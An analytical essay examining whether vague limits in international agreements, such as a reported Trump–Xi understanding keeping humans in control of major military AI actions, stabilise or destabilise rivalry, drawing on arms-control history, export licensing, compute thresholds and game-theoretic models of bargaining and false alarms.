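# Vague limits in AI agreements: do they stabilise or destabilise?

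## What an agreement can leave vague, and what stability means

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that artificial intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The word "major" surely covers launching a nuclear missile and surely excludes steering one drone around a tree. Nobody outside the two governments, and perhaps nobody inside them, can tell whether it covers a cyberattack on a port, a swarm of drones sent against a single radar station, or a ship's defences firing on an aircraft that might be civilian.

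Governments often leave limits this vague, sometimes on purpose, and people who study such agreements disagree about the effect. Some think vagueness helps an agreement last, because each side can sign without giving up its own position. Others think it makes agreements collapse, because sooner or later each side catches the other doing something it thought they had both ruled out. A more cynical view is that vagueness mostly gives bargaining power to whoever later decides what the words meant. Which view is right depends a good deal on what the parties left open and what counts as success.

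### Arms control, export control and licensing

Arms control is agreement between rivals, or possible rivals, to limit the weapons they hold, build, test or use. Each side accepts the limits because the other does. Some of these agreements are treaties, which are binding under international law, while others are political commitments between governments with no legal force. The most elaborate agreements include procedures for checking compliance. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia whose extension ran to February 2026, required the two countries to exchange data on their long-range nuclear weapons, share flight measurements from up to five missile tests a year, and admit each other's inspectors (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023, *Truth or Dare*). The same paper also gives an example of a much vaguer obligation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force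 since 1970, requires the five recognised nuclear powers only to pursue disarmament "in good faith".

Export controls are a government's restrictions on what firms and people under its jurisdiction may send abroad, and they don't require a rival's consent. The United States restricts advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and China restricts rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. These unilateral rules can still become part of an understanding between the two governments, because either can loosen its controls as part of a bargain, and both have. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, records that Washington eased some controls on AI chips while Beijing suspended its rare-earth controls until November 2026.

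An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the goods and destinations that need one. The exporter applies, naming the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS approves, refuses, or approves with conditions. BIS also publishes how it will review applications. Under a presumption of denial, exporters should expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, BIS does not commit to an answer in advance. A rule can therefore specify exactly which chips need a licence but leave open which sales BIS will approve. Much of American chip policy now relies on licences. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports Bessent's statement that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. It also reports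 that in the same week the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require licences for advanced AI chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to keep China from using computing power offshore.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, silence and non-verification

A phrase is ambiguous when it supports two or more distinct readings. Bessent also said that no major operation should start "without a human being involved". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Volný, asks whether a commander could satisfy this by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Each reading is clear enough on its own, but the wording doesn't settle which one applies.

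"Major" has a different problem, which is vagueness: some actions are certainly major, others certainly aren't, and some are borderline. "Significant" and "advanced" are vague in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, and the difference matters a lot for treaties. A speaker who uses an ambiguous word can clear it up by saying which sense they meant ("child" as anybody's offspring, or "child" as a young person). A speaker who uses a vague word can't settle a borderline case this way, because they never had an exact line in mind. They can announce that "child" will now mean anyone under eighteen, but then they are drawing a new line, not reporting what they meant.

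An interpreter faced with an ambiguous clause in an agreement can check the negotiating record and may find out which reading the parties intended, but a vague clause may have no intended answer to find. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1902 called a proposition vague when it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker, had he thought of some possible case, would have regarded it as "excluded or allowed". That definition nearly fits the case of two negotiators and a weapon that neither had thought of, where whoever decides if the agreement covers the weapon is making a new rule.

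Setting borderline cases apart also tends to leave some vagueness, because the line between borderline and clear cases is itself vague. Two governments might promise to talk whenever either comes "close to" a limit, but unless they put a number on "close", it will be unclear when they have to talk.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, on the ground that one vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones. Even if that is right as a theory of language, vagueness and ambiguity call for different drafting. Parties can settle an ambiguity by choosing between two readings, but there are thousands of places where someone might draw the line around "major", too many to compare side by side.

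An agreement can leave a subject out entirely, so there is no wording to interpret. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but does not mention conventional weapons there. A state that puts a conventional weapon in orbit does not break that ban, even if other states think it violates the spirit of the treaty.

Finally, a limit can be exact but unverified. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow announced a series of parallel cuts, mainly to their shorter-range nuclear weapons. Some of the pledges were specific, such as halving a particular stock of warheads, but the two sides had no agreed procedure for verifying them. Oliker and colleagues note that the United States still maintains that Russia never fully carried out its pledges.

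The Stanford encyclopedia distinguishes a clear question that we lack the means to answer from a question that is itself incomplete. How many warheads Russia destroyed is a clear question, and inspectors could get the answer. Whether a given cyberattack was "major" is an incomplete one, because inspectors could establish every fact about the attack and still not know. Verification therefore fixes an unverified limit but does little for an undefined one, where the parties never specified the object or the threshold.

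### Five places where an agreement can be open

Closing one of these leaves the others as they were.

- The thing limited. New START defined the weapons it covered in detail, and Russia has since built new ones of strategic range that escape the limits because their parameters don't match the definitions, as Oliker and colleagues report. A tight definition leaves things out. A loose one, such as "advanced AI", leaves the parties to argue over what is in.
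- The threshold: how many, how large, how serious. A number of warheads is a closed threshold and "major" is an open one.
- The method of checking, which may be satellites, inspections, exchanges of data, or nothing.
- The consequence of a breach. The NPT sets no penalty for a state that breaks it. American export law, by contrast, provides for fines and up to twenty years in prison.
- The interpreter. BIS decides in the first instance what its own regulations mean. Rival governments have no such authority above them, so either each decides for itself or they set up a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties settle questions of meaning and compliance. New START had one.

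A partly defined limit specifies some of these elements in the text and deliberately leaves others open. Judging by what the two governments have disclosed, the November 2026 understanding appears to leave all five open. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

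### Openness by design, by accident, and secrecy

Negotiators sometimes knowingly leave a gap in an agreement because they prefer it to a quarrel. Sometimes they run out of time, or their leaders announce an agreement before anyone has drafted it. In other cases, nobody yet knows how to measure the thing in question, or nobody has thought of it.

Gaps left knowingly and gaps left by accident look identical on paper. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails on AI, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they hadn't got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. That answer is consistent with tact, with haste, and with having no idea what to define. The difference probably shows only later. Parties who left a gap knowingly have some sense of where they disagree and a reason not to press the point, while those who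 left it by accident may believe they agree until the first hard case.

Secrecy about one's own capabilities is different from vague wording in an agreement, although much of the nuclear literature calls it "ambiguity" too. Oliker and colleagues use the word for deliberate obfuscation about arsenals and strategies, such as Britain's decision in 2021 to stop publishing the size of its stockpile, or Israel's long refusal to discuss its nuclear weapons. Such secrecy can occur even when a treaty's wording is exact. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia built one in that range, the 9M729, and by Oliker and colleagues' account hid its existence to avoid blame for the treaty's collapse. Moscow denied that the missile flew so far, so the dispute was about the missile rather than the meaning of the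 treaty's limits.

The same paper argues that secrecy can steady relations when it leads rivals to overestimate each other's strength and resolve, and can feed escalation when it leads them to underestimate these. That may well be true, but it concerns what rivals believe about each other's weapons and doesn't directly support the idea that loose wording has the same effect. A rival may be more careful if it overestimates your arsenal, but it's much less obvious that misjudging what you promised would make it more careful.

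### Three senses of stability

People who call an agreement stable may mean that it lasts, that the parties keep to it, or that it lowers the risk of an arms race or a crisis. Such a crisis can start with a false alarm, when one side mistakes permitted conduct for a violation.

An agreement can last without restraining the states that signed it. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United States and others renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. The pact is still in force. Judged only by how long it has lasted, it is among the most stable agreements of its century. It lasted partly because it required so little of governments, which kept a right of self-defence that the pact did not define and faced no body that could judge a breach.

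Parties can also keep an agreement while continuing to race in ways it does not limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each signatory's battleships, and the navies largely observed the cap while it lasted. They also turned to building cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number a navy could have.

So evidence that loosely worded agreements live longer isn't yet evidence that anybody holds back because of them.

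### Why limits on AI are hard to define

A nuclear missile has roughly one use, but the same AI model, running on the same chips, can draft contracts, help to write malicious code or sort through possible targets. Governments could agree to limit military use, but inspecting the hardware would not reveal such use. Limits on the hardware or the models themselves would also restrict hospitals and banks.

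Software is also very easy to copy. A trained model is a file of numbers, and its owner can't prove to a suspicious foreign government that no copy remains. By contrast, a Soviet inspector in 1988 could examine an American cruise missile in person before it was destroyed.

This is a large part of why proposals for limits so often turn to compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute comes from physical chips, which inspectors can count and customs officers can stop. Two units come up constantly. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and each achieving 40 per cent of that in practice:

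10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's performance in American export rules. It is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers used). A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, and so does one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations, so a manufacturer can't change the score merely by quoting a different kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold of 12 million TPP in the American chip rules corresponds to about 750 H200s.

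TPP measures how fast a chip can work, while a FLOP total measures how much computation a developer has done, so limiting one doesn't by itself limit the other. A developer whose chips are a quarter as fast can in principle reach the same total by using four times as many or running them four times as long.

A fixed compute limit also allows more capable systems over time, because researchers find better training methods and better data. Each year a developer can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. If the requirement halves every year, and two governments agree in 2026 to train nothing above 10^26 FLOP, then by 2029 a run at the limit would produce a system that would have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. To hold capability where it was, the governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP by 2029 and keep lowering it after that. Developers can also get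 better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training compute doesn't count.

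## The case that vagueness stabilises

Defenders of vague limits make four arguments. First, open wording lets rivals sign deals they could not otherwise reach. Two governments might never agree on a number for a training compute limit, for example. Second, vague limits stay usable as technology changes, while a fixed compute limit would soon need to be lowered, repeatedly, with a new agreement each time. Third, cautious governments will stay well back from a limit if they are unsure where it lies. Fourth, leaving some obligations open gives each side something to withdraw if the other cheats. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so one can be right while another is wrong.

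### Signing without settling the details

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, a deal is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. Enforcement is easier because each state can punish the other tomorrow for cheating today. But the states must first agree on a deal, and there are nearly always several possible deals, which the two sides rank differently. The longer the deal will bind, the more the choice matters, and the harder each side may hold out for the one it prefers.

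In Fearon's model, two states choose between deal x, which the first state prefers, and deal y, which the second prefers. Each holds out until one gives in, and meanwhile both bear the cost of having no agreement. The prize for holding out is the yearly difference between the two deals, added up over the whole future:

(x − y) / r

Here r is the rate at which the states discount the future, so a patient state has a low r. An advantage of 1 a year is worth 10 in total if r is 10 per cent, and 50 if r is 2 per cent. If neither side gives in at once, the expected delay before they agree, in years, is

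(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. Fearon gives an example with a gap of 1 between the deals, losses of 5 a year on each side and a discount rate of 10 per cent. The expected delay is then one year. If the states are more patient and discount at 2 per cent, it is five years.

Vague wording can narrow the gap. Suppose one government wants a limit on military AI to cover cyberattacks and the other doesn't. If the agreement says only "major military actions", each keeps some chance of getting its own reading later, so neither wins or loses the whole point by signing. If that shrinks the gap from 1 to a quarter, the expected delay for the patient states drops from five years to about fourteen months. Washington and Beijing did something similar in their 1982 communiqué on arms sales to Taiwan, which promised gradual reductions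 without a date.

This extends Fearon's model, which he does not himself apply to vague wording, but other scholars have linked vagueness to the same kind of quarrel. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (2012) notes that human rights agreements are less precise than other international agreements. This could mean that states don't take them seriously, but the paper considers another explanation, that states choose imprecise wording rationally, partly because they disagree about which version of a deal to adopt.

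Vagueness can stabilise an agreement only if both sides think they have a fair chance of having their interpretation adopted later. If one government will clearly end up deciding what "major" means, the other has good reason to fight over the word now.

Fearon himself raises the most awkward objection, which is that vague agreements are likely where states doubt that any deal would be enforceable. They "commit" to something loose for political purposes, and sign easily because they don't expect the text to bind them. In his account of Cold War arms control, John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, cared more about winning the propaganda battle than about reaching agreements in the 1950s, when the Americans had no good way to check Soviet arsenals. Once satellites made checking possible, the two sides argued hard over which missiles would count. A long fight over definitions may therefore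 be a good sign, because governments have little reason to spend years haggling over words they expect to ignore.

### Keeping up with the technology

Even a precise limit that both sides accept can go out of date. New START's definitions missed some of the weapons that Russia built later, and a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. A limit on "the most capable models of the day" would not need a new number whenever methods improve.

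The political scientist Barbara Koremenos makes a broader version of this argument in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016). States often cannot predict whether a deal will still benefit them in ten years, and she regards this uncertainty as a major reason why they break their promises. They should therefore break an agreement less often if it allows for surprises. She counts vague language as one way to do this, along with escape clauses, withdrawal clauses, expiry dates and reservations (declarations by which a state opts out of particular provisions). On her account, states choose vague language deliberately and expect the resulting agreements to affect what they do.

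The case for "soft law" is similar. The term covers commitments that are loosely worded, not fully binding, or without an outside body to interpret them. Scholars had reached no consensus on the concept when Guzman and Meyer wrote *International Soft Law* (2010). Soft commitments are easier to reach and restrict governments less. They also let governments learn. Two countries that don't yet know how to measure dangerous AI capabilities could promise restraint in general terms, watch what the next few generations of models can do, and write tighter terms later.

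But under open wording, somebody in 2029 will have to decide which models are "the most capable of the day", and both governments will have to accept the answer. So the argument holds only if the governments share at least a rough purpose and have some routine for applying the words to new cases. Without these, each government may update the limit in its own favour while believing that it is complying.

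Exact wording can be flexible too. Koremenos argued for expiry dates in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) because states that expect circumstances to change may otherwise refuse to commit, and a fixed term insures them against such changes. Two governments could agree to train no model above 10^26 FLOP for two years and then set a new limit, or they could put the limit in a technical annex that is easier to amend than the agreement itself. A short term also helps with the bargaining problem, because in Fearon's model states settle faster when the gains from a deal will last only a limited time.

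This is a serious objection, but when a precise limit expires, both sides have to agree again, and they may not. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. A vague promise with no end date stays in force unless somebody renounces it.

### Staying clear of an unclear edge

Governments may be more cautious when the limits in an AI agreement are vague, much as drivers may slow down when they don't know at what speed the police will stop them. Drivers who know that the police ignore anything under 10 miles an hour above the limit will often drive at 9 above.

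Suppose a government has promised not to build a "significant" military cluster of AI chips. It could build up to 120,000 chips, and it gains 1 unit of value from each thousand. Its rival will retaliate if the cluster passes some line between 80,000 and 120,000 chips, and the government thinks every point in that range is equally likely. It would lose 60 units if the rival retaliated. Each extra thousand chips above 80,000 raises the chance of retaliation by 2.5 percentage points, which is an expected loss of 1.5 units for a gain of 1, so the government stops at 80,000. If the two sides had agreed on a limit of exactly 100,000, it would have built 100,000.

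The vague wording held back the first government, but it loosens the limit for a government that would lose only 30 from retaliation. For this second government, each extra thousand chips has an expected cost of 0.75 and still brings a gain of 1, so it builds all 120,000 and accepts the retaliation. It would have obeyed an exact limit of 100,000, because the last 20,000 chips are worth only 20 to it.

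So the mechanism works only if a government would lose more from retaliation than it could gain from the whole uncertain range. This condition is easier to meet when the range is narrow. If the second government had known the line lay between 95,000 and 105,000, it would have stopped at 95,000.

Vagueness restrains the governments that already fear retaliation a great deal, which are the ones that least need restraining. Their caution may also wear off. A government that builds 90,000 chips and sees no reaction learns that the limit is higher, and can try 95,000 next. Its rival may mistake permitted building for cheating, a danger that critics of vagueness stress.

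### Keeping something to withdraw

The fourth argument comes from the economics of contracts. Economists had usually explained gaps in contracts by the cost of writing complete ones, or by people's inability to foresee everything. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argued that a gap can be part of a good design. When some conduct can't be verified, it is often best to leave other, verifiable conduct unspecified. A party who can't prove cheating to a court can then still respond by withholding something the contract left optional.

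Suppose, for example, that Washington lets Beijing buy a set number of chips each year, and customs officers can count them. In return, Beijing promises not to train models for attacks on power grids. American intelligence would learn of a breach within a year but couldn't prove it to anyone else. Breaking the promise would bring Beijing a one-time gain of 2, while the chips are worth 3 to it each year.

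If the agreement guarantees the chips, Washington can't stop selling them without breaking the agreement itself. As long as Washington keeps its word, Beijing loses nothing by cheating. If the agreement leaves the sales to Washington's discretion, Washington can end them, and Beijing loses 3 next year and every year after that. How much this matters today depends on the discount factor δ, the present value of receiving 1 a year from now. Beijing's loss is

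3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ / (1 − δ)

The threat deters cheating if this loss is at least 2, so δ must be at least 0.4. At a δ of 0.7, Beijing would lose 7 by cheating, so it keeps its promise. At 0.3, it would lose only about 1.3, so it cheats. If the agreement guaranteed two-thirds of the chips and left only sales worth 1 a year to discretion, δ would have to be at least 0.67 to deter cheating.

The example depends on American intelligence noticing a breach, since "unverifiable" here means only that Washington can't prove one. If American intelligence noticed only one breach in five, Beijing's expected loss at a δ of 0.7 would fall from 7 to 1.4, and Beijing would again gain by cheating.

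Washington must also keep selling as long as Beijing complies. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance each year that Washington will end sales for good anyway, perhaps because of an election. At the same δ of 0.7, future sales are then worth only about 1.6 to Beijing, less than the 2 it gains by cheating.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Sanga (2017) tested the idea on 422 contracts from large American technology companies. Many employers want departing executives to promise not to join a competitor. Courts outside California generally enforce such promises if they are reasonable, but Californian law makes them void. Only 26 per cent of the Californian contracts included one, against 85 per cent elsewhere. Of the Californian contracts that did, 83 per cent spread severance pay over at least the period of the ban, compared with 24 per cent elsewhere. A company could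 therefore stop paying as soon as its former executive joined a competitor. On Sanga's reading of the law, a Californian court would very probably not enforce the severance pay either, so each side could withhold its part of the deal if the other broke its promise.

In Sanga's model, the employer has a reason to stay honest because future recruits can see how it treated the last one. It earns 1 in each round if it keeps the bargain. When a contract fixes wages but leaves severance open, the employer can gain only 1 extra by cheating, so it does better by staying honest if its discount factor is above 1/2. With no contract, it could withhold wages too and gain 2 extra, so its discount factor would have to be above 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, the employer therefore stays honest under the partial contract but would cheat without one. Above 2/3, its concern for future business is enough to keep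 it honest without a contract.

This is evidence for leaving part of a deal open, but the fixed part matters just as much, and an employee can sue for unpaid wages, while neither Washington nor Beijing can sue the other. The evidence also supports discretion, which is not the same as vagueness. An agreement could define the chips and the forbidden training exactly, and state that Washington may stop selling whenever it believes that Beijing has cheated. Vague wording about what Beijing promised would probably weaken the threat, since Beijing has to know which conduct will lead Washington to stop selling. Case-by-case review of export licences comes close to this kind of discretion, but it can work as enforcement only if Beijing can tell whether a refusal is punishment for cheating or has some other reason.

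### "Disciplined ambiguity" after New START

*The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, a 2026 Brookings proposal by Nelson and O'Hanlon, applies several of these ideas to nuclear weapons. They argue that binding ceilings suited two roughly equal powers but don't suit three. They cite Pentagon figures that put China's arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 now, with perhaps 1,000 by 2030. Under equal limits for the United States, Russia and China, Russia and China together could hold twice as many warheads as the United States. If their combined total were capped at the American level, at least one of them would have to accept half the American number or less. Nelson and O'Hanlon think that Washington would refuse equal limits, and that Moscow and Beijing would refuse a combined cap below the total for the United States, Britain and France.

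They would therefore set no exact ceiling. Governments would endorse benchmarks for total forces that discourage "major expansions above current levels" but allow some growth. The commitments on information would be more specific. Governments would exchange data and declare what forces they plan to build, and monitoring would check whether their conduct fits those plans without trying to confirm exact numbers. The exchanges would cover shorter-range nuclear weapons and missile defences as well as long-range forces, and would include Britain and France. Operational details would stay secret. This could begin with parallel political declarations, alongside a renewed promise not to resume nuclear test explosions.

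Nelson and O'Hanlon call this "disciplined ambiguity". They argue that planners who know little about a rival's forces assume the worst and build accordingly, while an exact number that nobody can check gives false precision. Disclosure is meant to keep the uncertainty within bounds. That requires believable declared plans and a meaningful benchmark, and China's growth would test both. Washington would surely call a two-thirds increase, from 600 warheads to 1,000, a major expansion, and Beijing could answer that it was still catching up.

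Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, starts from much the same problem and wants a treaty. Albertson, who helped negotiate New START, would also drop the central ceilings or set them safely above the old ones, so that the United States could respond to China. But he would legally bind Washington and Moscow to data exchanges and inspections, including inspections of warhead storage sites, for five years with an option of five more. He thinks that Russia and China don't share American hopes for risk reduction, and that governments have quickly ignored or broken recent political statements.

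The two proposals differ more over whether disclosure should be compulsory than over numbers. Nelson and O'Hanlon reply in effect that the conditions for a treaty don't exist now, and that declarations could start without one. But declarations would mean China volunteering information about a build-up that it has kept largely opaque. Albertson would offer Russia and China a separate treaty with the United States, Britain and France on sharing information and limited access, but he thinks China might refuse that too.

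## The case that vagueness destabilises

Critics of vague limits can accept that loose wording helps governments to sign. They think the problems come afterwards, when two rivals interpret the same words differently. Relations can then break down even if both governments are honest.

### Reading the text in one's own favour

Under the promise not to build a "significant" military cluster of AI chips, the line might lie anywhere between 80,000 and 120,000 chips. Suppose both governments build 105,000. Each knows what its own cluster is for, and has generals who want the chips and lawyers who can argue that 105,000 isn't significant. It knows the size of the other's cluster but has to guess its purpose. So each can sincerely believe that it has complied and the other has cheated. If one then expands its cluster in response, the other sees an unprovoked second violation.

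A government could still build 105,000 under an exact limit of 100,000, but it would know that it had broken the limit and would expect a reaction.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, notes that the line between compliance and violation became fuzzier as arms control spread beyond nuclear tests. A country has either tested a bomb or not, but the rules on biological weapons permit defensive work and prohibit offensive work, and the two can look much the same.

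### Small steps and conspicuous lines

A government can also cross a vague line so gradually that the other side never has a good moment to object. Suppose your rival adds 5,000 chips at a time. Each addition does you 2 units of harm, and responding would do you 10, so you let each one pass. After eight additions, your rival has 40,000 more chips and you have suffered 16 units of harm. Responding to the first addition would have done you less harm if it had stopped the whole build-up, but at that point you could object to only 5,000 chips.

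An exact limit changes what both sides expect to happen after a step from 99,000 to 104,000 chips, even though the step itself is no bigger. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how rivals who barely communicate still manage to stop at the same place. Each stops where it expects the other to expect it to stop, which has to be a point that stands out from its surroundings. When he asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. "No poison gas" works as a limit in war for the same reason, while "a little gas" doesn't, because each side would have to guess how much, where and against whom. Once a government lets a rival step over a conspicuous line, neither can easily say where the next stopping place is, so even a small crossing matters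 a lot.

A limit can be exact without being conspicuous. A government that accepted an arbitrary limit of 1.37 × 10^26 FLOP would struggle to explain why 1.4 × 10^26 was intolerable. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon is conspicuous even though it contains no number. Much of what governments might want to limit in AI has no such natural break, because capability tends to rise gradually with more compute and better methods. Negotiators would have to create a conspicuous point themselves, perhaps at a round number such as 10^26 FLOP.

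### After detection

Even a clear violation may go unpunished. Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a cheater only if the cheater expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He returned to this point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and Roberts's paper goes through his answers.

Iklé divided military responses to cheating into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the military situation that would have existed without the agreement. These are a weak deterrent, because the cheater gains if nobody notices and otherwise ends up no worse off than if it had never signed ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off, but they require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". Its leaders may prefer to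 let the matter drop to protect a larger policy. Iklé also expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget.

A vague text makes all this harder, because the injured government has to show both what its rival did and that the agreement prohibited it. Even the facts can be hard to prove. Roberts recounts that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, and failed to persuade many of its own friends. He adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in penalties. If the wording is loose, they can argue about its meaning too. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with Moscow, complained that debate over Soviet violations had become a quibble over "technical and legalistic trivia". He thought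 it distracted Americans from the state of their own forces.

### Assuming the worst

Military planners must decide years ahead what they will need. Under an exact limit of 100,000 chips, a planner can prepare for 100,000 plus whatever the rival might hide. Under a limit on "significant" clusters, a cautious planner will prepare for 120,000 or more and ask for a bigger cluster at home. The rival's planners see that cluster and do the same. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the general problem that measures one state takes for its own safety can make others feel less safe, especially when they can't tell defence from offence.

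The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* (2026) argues that New START's verified rules gave leaders time to decide in a crisis, and that the treaty's end leaves governments with "strategic guesswork".

But uncertainty doesn't always lead planners to assume the worst. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) found that after the brief "missile gap" scare, when Americans wrongly thought they had fallen behind, American forecasts underestimated the future size of Soviet offensive forces. His evidence included 51 predictions that two defence secretaries gave to Congress about deployments that had not visibly begun. However, a government that has guessed too low may react sharply when it finds out.

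Exact terms wouldn't remove all suspicion either. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, warned that even with adequate inspection it might be hard to tell whether the Soviet Union sought superiority or stable deterrence. Moscow could comply fully with an agreement while giving up only forces that its new weapons were making superfluous.

### A later government

The people who negotiate a vague clause often know roughly what the other side would find intolerable, but their successors have only the text. A new government can adopt a broader reading that suits its plans, as the Reagan administration did in 1985 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 limit on missile defences. A government that does this can change its conduct immediately and still claim to comply. If the limit were exact, it would have to break the agreement or withdraw, and withdrawal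 often requires months of notice.

The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI looks especially vulnerable to a change of leadership, because their successors will not even have an agreed text to reinterpret.

### A repeated game with false alarms

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled how false alarms affect cooperation, using a cartel as the example. The members agree to hold back production to keep the price up, but each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less. If the members ignored low prices, all of them would cheat. So they respond to low prices with price wars, and in the model these wars keep breaking out even though nobody has cheated.

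The same reasoning works for two governments and an AI limit, with intelligence reports in place of prices. Each year each government complies or cheats:

- If both comply, each gets 3.
- A government that cheats while the other complies gets 5.
- If both cheat, each gets 1.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and that once either government perceives a violation, cooperation ends for good and both get a payoff of 1 a year. Let p be the probability that, in a year when one government cheats, the other perceives a violation. Let q be the probability of a false alarm, in which either government perceives a violation in a year when both complied.

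Getting 1 a year for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If V is the value of complying this year and every year while the deal lasts, then

V = 3 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × V + q × 10]

which gives

V = 10 + 2 / (0.1 + 0.9q)

The fraction at the end is what the deal adds to having no deal. Call it W. A government that cheats for one year gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. It also raises the chance that cooperation ends from q to p, and if cooperation ends it loses W from next year on. So complying is rational only if

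0.9 × (p − q) × W ≥ 2

Putting in the value of W and simplifying gives

p ≥ 0.11 + 2q

With no false alarms, the deal is worth 30 to each side, and a detection probability (p) of 0.11 is enough to make compliance rational, so even rather poor intelligence will do. With a false alarm in one year out of five, p has to be at least 0.51. The deal then lasts five years on average, even if nobody cheats, and its value falls to about 17. If the yearly probability of a false alarm is above about 0.44, p would have to exceed 1, so no amount of detection makes compliance rational.

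False alarms do damage in two ways, which is why the formula contains a 2. They make the deal worth less, so a cheater has less to lose. They also mean the deal could well collapse even if nobody cheats, so cheating adds less to the risk. Reducing q by 0.1 therefore helps as much as raising p by 0.2, and clearer wording may be a cheaper way to reduce q than more spies are to raise p.

On this argument, vague wording raises q, the chance of a false alarm, because permitted conduct looks like cheating. It may also lower p, the chance of detecting cheating, because small steps never look like a clear violation. The risk of reinterpretation makes the deal harder to sustain. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a later government will reread the text and end the deal for good, the p needed rises from 0.11 to about 0.23, even with no false alarms.

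Punishment can be temporary, as it is in Green and Porter's cartels. If the governments suspend cooperation for five years and then resume it, the condition becomes

p ≥ 0.27 + 2q

With q at 0.2, the deal is worth about 21.5 instead of 17, because a false alarm does less harm. But a cheater who is caught also loses less, so p has to be at least 0.67. A one-year suspension would be too mild to deter anybody in this example, even if the other side was certain to notice the cheating.

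The model leaves out communication, but a worried government can ask questions before it reacts. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 partly for this purpose. The model also doesn't show how much vagueness raises q. Defenders of vagueness would say that it lowers q, because governments that fear retaliation stay well back from an unclear limit. But governments that fear retaliation less may build all the way through the uncertain range. The net effect on q depends on how many governments are of each kind and whether the rival knows which kind it is facing.

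### The long wait for very capable AI

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues more broadly against uncertainty in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Kreps thinks the years before it arrives are more dangerous than its arrival, because neither rival will know what the other can do, what it intends, or what it would fight over. AI progress is mostly in data, code and private computing clusters, which outsiders can't count the way they count missiles. She points to 1945–62, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

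She proposes getting through this period faster, with enough openness that governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as published tests and the scale of training runs. She also hopes AGI itself would help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

Miles Brundage objects in the same collection that speed makes things worse because companies and governments cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Kreps also assumed a wait of 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

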